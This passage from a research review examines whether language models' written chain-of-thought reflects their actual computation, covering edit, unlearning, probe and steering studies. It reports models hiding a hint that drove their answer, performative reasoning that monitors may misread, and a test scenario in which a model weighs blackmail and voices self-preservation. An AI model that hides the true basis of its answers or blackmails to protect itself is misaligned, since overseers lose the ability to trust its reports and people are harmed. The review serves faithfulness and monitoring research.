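On AQuA, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three lowest-scoring tasks. LogiQA had the second-highest score even though reasoning barely improved accuracy there, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting from it. The scores for inserted mistakes are higher on every task, but chance may account for some of the difference. The model writes a new continuation after the mistake, and this sometimes leads to a different answer even when no mistake was inserted.

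### Whether larger models rely less on their reasoning

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less compute: how often a model's answer with its full reasoning differs from its answer with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

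Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found a flaw in it. Weak models often favour one letter. A model that always answers (A) gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it appears to ignore its reasoning when it actually can't do the task. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model picked the same letter as before. They then divided the original rate of matching answers with and without reasoning by this rate.

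After the correction, the weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but the score followed accuracy much more closely. R² rose from 0.025 to 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness.

Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. Suppose a model always answers four-option questions correctly. Its answer is always the same with and without reasoning, but after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The model that always answers (A) scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The correction therefore gives accurate models high unfaithfulness scores almost automatically. The original measure also has a problem, since it gives both models the same score.

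Letter preferences don't explain the whole trend, because larger models in the Llama 2 family relied less on their reasoning with or without the correction. The turning point was somewhere below 7 billion parameters for Llama 2 and at about 1 billion for the Pythia models, so it isn't specific to 13 billion.

Xin (October 2026) reported the opposite trend in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* The models had to track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin changed one of these written arrangements and checked whether the model continued from the changed version. For example, if the boxes hold B, A, C, D and the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, the correct result is B, A, D, C. If Xin changes the written arrangement to C, A, B, D, a model that follows the edit will write C, A, D, B.

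The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit through to the final answer 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families also followed edits more often as they grew. Without written steps, no model did better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

The studies differ in almost every respect:

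| | Models | Task | Measure | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | One Anthropic family, 0.8 to 175 billion parameters | Multiple choice and addition | Does removing all the reasoning change the answer? | Reliance mostly falls above 13 billion |
| Bentham and colleagues | Three open families, 0.07 to 70 billion | The same | The same, with a correction for letter preferences | Reliance falls in Llama 2 |
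| Xin | 25 open models and training checkpoints, up to 14 billion | Tracking swaps | Does the answer follow an edited step? | Reliance rises to nearly 100% |

Xin's largest models are about the size at which reliance on written reasoning began to fall in Lanham and colleagues' study, so the two studies' size ranges hardly overlap. Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare models from 2023 with newer ones. The task probably matters more than model size. Many models can answer a school science question without written reasoning, but none of Xin's could track four swaps without it.

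The choice of measure could reverse the trend even on the same models. On two-swap problems, the accuracy of post-trained Qwen3 models answering without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Larger models' answers with and without steps would therefore match more often, and Lanham and colleagues' measure would show larger models relying less on the steps. On longer problems, answers without steps are close to random at every size, so the same measure should show high reliance for all the models.

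Xin's measure also depends on the model's ability. The smallest base Qwen3 model returned to the correct arrangement after only 4% of edits, but it wrote some other wrong arrangement after 77%. It had lost track of the swaps, so these errors don't show that it ignored its text. Xin therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit, and larger models still followed edits more often. But a model counts as following an edit only if it also carries out the remaining swaps correctly, which is harder for small models. The result is therefore better evidence for larger models following written steps more accurately than for their depending more on those steps.

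These studies suggest that a model depends on its text for what it can't work out without writing. Larger models rely less on the text for tasks they have learned to do without it. Xin expects reliance on the text to eventually fall for short chains of swaps too, for the same reason.

### Errors that a model can repair

Larger models are also better at recovering from some mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school maths problem, edited in one of five ways. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players, and the edited solution contains the error 9 × 4 = 15. Errors like this reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and larger models' accuracy by much less.

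This need not contradict Xin, because the edits differ. After the arithmetic edit, the problem still gives 9 and 4, so a capable model can recalculate 36. An edited arrangement of boxes looks as valid as the correct one, and a model could find the error only by redoing every swap from the start. Xin therefore treats recovering from a local error and relying on a written state as separate abilities, both of which can improve with model size.

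The inserted-mistake test can't distinguish a model that catches and corrects the error from one that ignores the text. Both give the same final answer, so both count as post-hoc. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the model followed a false step. Another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's edits converted 240 minutes of jogging to 14,400 seconds, which is still correct, yet even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy after edits of this kind.

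### Task difficulty

In September 2026, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to tell repairing apart from ignoring. They took reasoning that had led a model to the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could carry on as if nothing had happened, point out the error and correct it, or end up with a wrong answer. They ran this on school maths problems (GSM8K), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard:

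| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before editing | Wrong after the edit: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The harder the questions were for Gemma, the more often an edit led it to a wrong answer. Llama showed much the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gave wrong answers after an edit far less often, and the rate didn't consistently rise with difficulty.

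Jia and Mu changed numbers or arithmetic operations on GSM8K, but on the other question sets they inserted text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. To separate the effect of edit type from that of difficulty, they also tried text edits on GSM8K, where Gemma went wrong 6.5% of the time, and number edits on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, where it went wrong 64.5% of the time. Difficulty matters even when the kind of edit stays the same.

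In the paper's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. Those shares understate how much the kind of edit matters. On the same arithmetic task, text edits led to wrong answers 18.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for number edits.

The attempt to separate repairing from ignoring was less successful. A language model classified the transcripts, and the share of unharmed cases it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of its instructions. The count of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, but the automatic scoring used to produce it overcounted on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators found that the edit had misled Gemma in 24% of cases on that benchmark, compared with 44% in the original labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the benchmarks stay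 in the same order but the differences between them are smaller.

Difficulty here means how often the model gets such questions wrong, not how much it needs written steps. Among MMLU subjects, the share of edits that led to wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. A question about a fact may need no intermediate steps. If the model hasn't learned the fact, a sentence that confidently names the wrong option may be enough to make it choose that option. The answer then depends on the text even though the model isn't using the text to compute anything. Researchers face the same ambiguity when they edit a message from another agent.

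### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, scored individual sentences for 16 models, including several proprietary ones that were at or near the frontier at the time. Their method needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Step sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when the model gets only that sentence of its reasoning. (The sufficiency defined at the start of this report concerns the reasoning as a whole.) They combine the two:

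```
score = step necessity × (1 − step sufficiency)
```

If a response has six sentences, removing two of them changes the answer, and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28. The two components for some of the models were:

| Model | Film reviews: necessity / sufficiency | School maths: necessity / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% |
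| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks determines whether a model does so, but the data don't support such a strong conclusion.

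The prompts for both tests still include the original question. When GPT-5.4 gets the film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it can judge the review again from scratch. Its 98.2% sufficiency may therefore show only that it can classify film reviews. Jia and Mu had their models continue the reasoning in the same turn because they worried the models would otherwise start over, but the question is still in the models' input there too.

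The figures for o4-mini are suspicious in the other direction. Each review is either positive or negative, so even guessing should match the original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time, even with the review in its prompt. The software may have often failed to extract an answer and counted the failure as a change, which would both lower sufficiency and raise necessity. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault in a news-classification test, and fixing it reduced Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

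Similar doubts apply to Kimi-K2.5, which the paper describes as needing the structure of reasoning but not its content. On maths, its accuracy was 2% without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a sentence rarely mattered. But when Kimi classified film reviews without reasoning, it got 0–3% right, again far worse than guessing. Its answers may have been in a form that the software couldn't read.

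The claim about training is also uncertain. The DeepSeek models here, too, learned from R1's outputs rather than through their own reinforcement learning. The counterexample is Grok-4's reasoning mode, but Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they classed it as lacking this training because of how it behaved, so the argument is partly circular.

Low necessity can also mean that the reasoning is redundant. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one sentence changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time. A doctor who lists five findings that support the same diagnosis would usually keep the diagnosis if someone crossed one out.

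Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one sentence can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply about 1,000 routes. But if each route is enough by itself, two routes can keep the answer from ever changing, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. One of these routes can be the question itself.

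### Where in the reasoning an edit matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead of counting changed answers. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and recorded the percentage by which the model's preference for the right answer over the next-best one fell. A drop from 4 units to 2 gives a score of 50%. A negative score means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer. On logic puzzles, Gemma-2-9B was 99% accurate but had an average score of −52.5%.

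They define the reasoning horizon as the step with the highest average score, excluding the first step. They report that it comes 70–85% of the way through the text and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. They suggest that developers could cut the text after it.

Individual results vary more than that range suggests. The horizon fell at step 5 or 6 of 8 on school maths and at steps 9 to 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On the logic puzzles, it fell at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, which left no later steps that could stop mattering. The definition also guarantees a horizon, because any set of scores has a highest value and every score after it is lower.

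Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their design, a late edit with little effect is hard to interpret because all the earlier steps stay in place. The model may not need the edited step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to reach the answer.

Other studies give mixed support for the idea that late steps matter less. In Jia and Mu's experiment, edits a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way through. The rate falls partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect. But on Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, shortened reasoning seldom led to the final answer until the last two sentences. The point after which edits stop mattering seems to depend on the task and the model, and some chains may not have one.

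### Text the model would not have written

All these edits insert words the model didn't choose or remove words it did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects the results. In one of their scenarios, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning.

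The imported sentences had effects close to zero, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. About a quarter of the imported sentences had no visible effect even on the text immediately around them, compared with 11% of the model's own. The two sets may also have differed in how forceful they were, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference. Still, a test that uses unnatural edits can make it look as though a model's reasoning doesn't affect its behavior, when only the edits have no effect. This is less of a concern for Xin's edits, which match the format of the model's own steps.

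Deleting a sentence has a different drawback, because the model may write the same idea again later. Some researchers try to remove a step from the model's weights instead, while Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. Statements of self-preservation, such as the model declaring that its survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, but removing them had larger effects. When the researchers measured importance without repeated regeneration, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

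Editing one sentence at a time can also miss an influence that builds up gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model a professor's hint and collected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more text they moved, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. In a case like this, removing any single sentence would change little, even though the whole text steers the model towards the answer.

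## Evidence from inside the model

When asked whether Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Llama-3-8B wrote that he is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at maths. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used another model to change that sentence so that it called Eminem a talented mathematician. If Llama still answers no after such an edit, the output doesn't show why. Llama may never have used the sentence, or it may have relied on the fact that Eminem is a rapper and retrieved that fact from its weights once the text no longer supplied it.

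An edit can also make the reasoning look more faithful than it is, because a confident falsehood may change the answer by itself, as with the earlier questions about global facts. Tutek and colleagues therefore separate contextual faithfulness (whether the answer follows the text in view) from parametric faithfulness (whether the text matches the knowledge and computation in the model's weights). Editing the text tests only contextual faithfulness. To test parametric faithfulness, researchers have to change the weights, or read and change the activations.

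### Forgetting one step

Tutek and colleagues' test works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once with reasoning. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, train a separate copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. The training changes only the part of each layer that earlier research identified as a store of facts. It targets only content words, because otherwise the model tends to forget how to write reasoning at all.
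4. Ask each copy the question again, with no reasoning in view. If any copy changes its answer, the reasoning counts as faithful.

They tried this on four small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini) and four sets of questions about science, sport and general knowledge. Depending on the model and the question set, 22–71% of the chains counted as faithful. Corrupting a sentence in the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed fewer answers than this method did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

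Three controls tested whether the training made the target sentence less likely without changing much else. The training cut that sentence's probability by 19–72% on average. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points, and about 95% to 99.5% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same.

The remaining few percent matter, because a chain has about eight sentences and needs only one changed answer to count as faithful. If forgetting a sentence has a 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, the chance of at least one accident in eight is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, as high as the lowest rate in the study. The rates for single sentences are safer to compare. Forgetting a sentence changed the answer to its own question 8–32% of the time, which was at least three times the rate for the other questions in every combination. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, the two rates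 were 19.8% and 1.7%. (The rate for other questions is an average over the five rounds, so the damage after the last round may be greater.)

The training therefore has a much larger effect on the question the sentence came from, but it may still remove more than the sentence states. Testing the model on a question about magnets can't show whether unlearning that Eminem is a rapper also damaged other knowledge about Eminem. A closer control would unlearn a sentence on the same subject that has no bearing on the answer, and check that the answer stays the same.

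Training harder makes the problem worse, as a trial on 30 questions with Llama-3-8B shows:

| Learning rate | Fall in the sentence's probability | Other questions' answers changed, per sentence | Own answer changed by at least one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.00001 | 39.4% | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 21.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 40.5% | 96.7% |

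Across all such trials, the fall in the sentence's probability correlated at about 0.93 with the share of chains that counted as faithful. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But damage to the model's answers on other questions rises with both measures, and could also explain the correlation. At the highest learning rate, this damage alone would change almost every answer at least once. For the main experiment, Tutek and colleagues chose settings that left about 95% of the other answers intact.

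If no answer changes, the reasoning may be unfaithful, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, but this holds only if the changes that did occur were due to the sentence's content.

Because the copies answer without seeing any reasoning, a changed answer shows only that a sentence states something the model relies on when it answers directly. It doesn't show that the model uses the sentence once it has written it. In the terms introduced earlier, this is evidence of explanatory faithfulness but not of causal faithfulness. The test also excludes every question on which reasoning changes the answer, which is where the written text is most likely to matter. Zaman and Srivastava had to exclude such questions too when they applied the method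 to reasoning that omitted a hint.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model was made to forget the step. A step that looks decisive to a reader will often have made little difference to the model's answer.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning

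Reading activations takes less compute than retraining a model for every sentence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They trained the probes on activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning, using two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.9 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them.

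Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 100% by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

Boppana and colleagues tracked answers throughout the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A probe on a single word's activations did little better than guessing, so they used one that learns which words to draw on and combines their activations. They compared this probe with two other ways of finding the answer early. In one, they stopped the model partway and made it choose an answer. In the other, they gave the unfinished text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could label the text as not yet indicating an answer.

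On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. In one example of what Boppana and colleagues call performative text, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 wrote any of this.

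They measured the effect by comparing how quickly the two accuracies rose as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means that additional text helped the probe and the monitor about equally:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The scores for both models are lower on the harder questions, though GPT-OSS's is still substantial. The score compares slopes rather than levels, so a constant lead for the probe over the monitor doesn't raise it. The probe stayed somewhat ahead even on GPQA-Diamond. Part of any lead comes from the design, since the probe always guesses while the monitor may decline to.

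Model size had an effect similar to that of question difficulty. On MMLU, a probe could read the answer of the full R1 (671 billion parameters) early in its reasoning. For the smallest model trained on R1's outputs (1.5 billion parameters), the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Whether reasoning counts as performative therefore depends on how easy the question is for the particular model.

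Some of the text does reflect changes inside the model. R1 initially favoured the wrong answer to a Python question because it applied the rules of an older version. At step 38 its reasoning text identified the difference, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. In MMLU responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, backtracking, reconsideration and stated realisations appeared about half as often per step as in the other responses. But these passages didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a monitor can't use an individual "wait" to tell when the model's internal answer changed.

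### From a readable answer to a cause

A probe can predict a model's choice without detecting a decision. In part of the BFCL set, none of the available tools suits the request, so anyone who saw the prompt could tell that the model shouldn't call one. The activations just before the reasoning contain information about the prompt, and a probe could use it to predict the choice even if the model hadn't yet decided. The same doubt applies to probe readings from agents that yield to a majority.

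Steering is a stronger test. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the early activations before tool calls and before other responses, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

```
direction = average before tool calls − average before other responses
new activation = old activation + strength × direction
```

A negative strength pushes the model away from a call. At the strongest settings, the decision changed in these shares of 100 test cases:

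| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. When steering changed the decision, the reasoning usually supported the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play songs. Steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. On When2Call, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's switches towards a call. They labelled 53 as resting on invented facts, settings or intentions, and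 the other five as dismissing a stated obstacle.

This shows that the direction affects the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers found the direction in early activations but applied it throughout the response, including while the model wrote its reasoning. The push may have worked by changing the reasoning, which then changed the decision. One of their own comparisons points that way. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push towards a call changed 29% of Qwen's decisions on When2Call, compared with 62% with reasoning on. If the early state had already settled the matter, reasoning shouldn't have made the model so much easier to steer. (It also gave the researchers more words at which to apply the push, so the comparison isn't clean.)

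*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this doubt by intervening at single positions in a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" at the line break changed the likely last word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The experiment shows that the early state is a cause of the later word and that it acts at the line break.

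For tool calls, researchers could steer a model only at the last word of the prompt, then copy the resulting reasoning into an unsteered model. If the unsteered model made the same call, the written reasoning would be enough to transmit the effect of steering. Otherwise, the effect would have to reach the decision by another path.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) addresses a different doubt, that steering might only make a tool's name more likely as output, as it could at the last layer. Across eight models, adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the call in 56–78% of the pairs tested. Further tests indicated that the models made part of the choice before the output layer.

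Boppana and colleagues also stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the text after that point was unnecessary for getting the answer right. That text may still influence the answer when the model does write it, since the full reasoning could have changed the answer to some questions.

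### Written arithmetic compared with internal computation

Lindsey and colleagues use circuit tracing to try to recover the steps between a model's input and output. They build a replacement for the model out of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, then map how these features influence one another. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this in the real model, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and Claude answered Sacramento.

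In a maths example from Anthropic's summary of this research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude works backwards from a chosen final number to steps that lead to it, but writes them out as a forward calculation. The example shows that such reasoning occurs, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes.

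Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, more systematically studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, for example, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. In 256 such sums, they changed a digit and checked the next result. If 511 + 30 is changed to 611 + 30, a model that uses the written numbers should continue with 641. On average, GPT-OSS-20B followed the change only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it wrote the original total about half the time.

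Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases the model had reached its answer independently of the written reasoning. But the original question and the other steps were still in its context, so the model could also have recalculated the total. When they let it continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of a sample of 60. Other continuations look more like justification. In one, after an edit introduced a wrong 500 into 252 + 175, the model subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct 427.

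They then changed the model's internal representation of the number at one layer at a time. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original result when the change came earlier or later. Their explanation is that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and the model then draws on other parts of the text. To test this, they set the model's attention pattern to the one it has on unaltered text. As they predicted, the model then relied more on the altered number.

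So a model may use a written number under normal conditions but stop using it because someone has changed it. An edit that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use the original step. This behavior was clearest for one of the five steps studied, and errors are unusually easy to detect in a task this simple.

### Putting internal states into words

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced VERITAS, which translates internal states into words and uses them to detect unfaithful reasoning. It relies on a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the model's state would, on average, affect its final-layer states at that point and later in the text:

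```
word probabilities = softmax(W × normalise(J × h))
```

Here h is the state at some layer, J is the average effect for that layer, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to score words for output. The result is a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it writes them.

VERITAS divides each chain of thought into five phases and compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question. The comparison yields a set of words associated with faithful reasoning, such as "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then predicts faithfulness from where these words appear across layers and phases, how strongly they appear, and how the pattern changes. In unfaithful chains, words about the context faded early, and words about explaining and reporting dominated.

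The researchers tested the method on 1,016 chains whose labels depend on whether the text states that a hint was used, and on 1,304 labelled by experts. Its average balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.749 using Qwen3-4B and 0.737 using Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternatives reached 0.655 and 0.644. Results ranged from 0.88 on the hint data to about 0.62 on difficult biomedical questions. These figures come from whichever combination of features scored best, so they may be somewhat too high.

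The experiment shows less than the name VERITAS suggests. The researchers obtained the internal states by running finished chains of thought through Qwen or Llama, but most of those chains came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. VERITAS therefore mostly describes how one model processes another model's reasoning. That can help flag suspicious text, but it can't reveal what the model that wrote the chain computed and left out. The labels have a related limit, because the experts couldn't see that computation either.

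Some of the expert-labelled chains come from Llama-3.1-8B. If VERITAS did better on those chains with Llama's internal states than with Qwen's, that would suggest it detects something about the computation behind the text. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text would show how much the internal states add.

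## Whether the measures agree

If hint tests, text edits and interventions inside the model all measured the same property, reasoning that scored well on one test should tend to score well on the others. Wang and colleagues checked this on a small scale, using Llama-3.1-8B and logic questions. Their own score measures how much the answer depends on internal features that are active both with and without written reasoning. It correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and at 0.25 with Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. They expected weak correlations because the tests intervene on different things. But researchers call all of these scores faithfulness, so a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which kind of faithfulness it measures.

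### One set of texts, three classifiers

Even a single test can give several results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, went back to the 10,276 answers that had switched to a hinted option in the earlier study of 12 open-weight models. This time, three classifiers checked the same reasoning texts for an acknowledgement:

- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found one in 74.4% of the texts.
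- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the texts where it found nothing, gave 82.6%. The vote can only add acknowledgements, so this rate had to be at least as high as the search's.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The size of the disagreement depends on the hint:

| Hint | Search plus vote | Sonnet | Same verdict | κ |
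|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Grader's expected letter | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the professor's opinion, one method accepts 97.3% of the texts and the other 53.9%. If they decided independently, they would agree on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 53.7% of them. They actually agree on 56.5%, so κ = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

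When the measures disagreed about the professor, it was almost always because the search and vote accepted a text that Sonnet rejected. This happened with 883 texts, and the reverse with only two. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The search accepts the text because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

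Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems better suited to this test. Every text in the set comes from a model that changed its answer when the hint appeared, so unless the change was due to chance, a text that attributes the answer to independent analysis omits the reason for the change. Sonnet isn't always the stricter judge, though. It accepted a vague remark about the "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. There are no human labels to settle such cases.

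Similar percentages can also hide disagreement about individual texts. For the grader hint, the two rates differ by 2.9 points, but the methods classified 543 of 2,829 texts differently. These disagreements mostly cancel out in the average, but they would matter to someone who wanted to pick out the unfaithful texts.

The ranking of models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with the search and vote, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there are only 12 models. Without Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the correlation would be 0.93. Seed-1.6-Flash is last with all three classifiers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is always first or second.

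Some scoring choices matter less. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning in different languages, scored the effects of each intervention in three ways, and the scores correlated at 0.67 or higher. Which languages and tasks had more faithful reasoning varied more between models, with pairwise correlations from 0.10 to 0.52.

### Comparing the measures with expert labels

Human labels might seem to offer a way to decide which measure is right. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each text in three rounds:

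1. Each expert independently judged whether the text was faithful, how confident they were, and which steps were at fault.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, and worked out a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness.
3. They checked each other's labels against this list and discarded any case they still couldn't agree on.

The experts' final κ ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. This agreement is high, but they reached it after two rounds of discussion, so it doesn't show how often two experts would agree if they worked separately.

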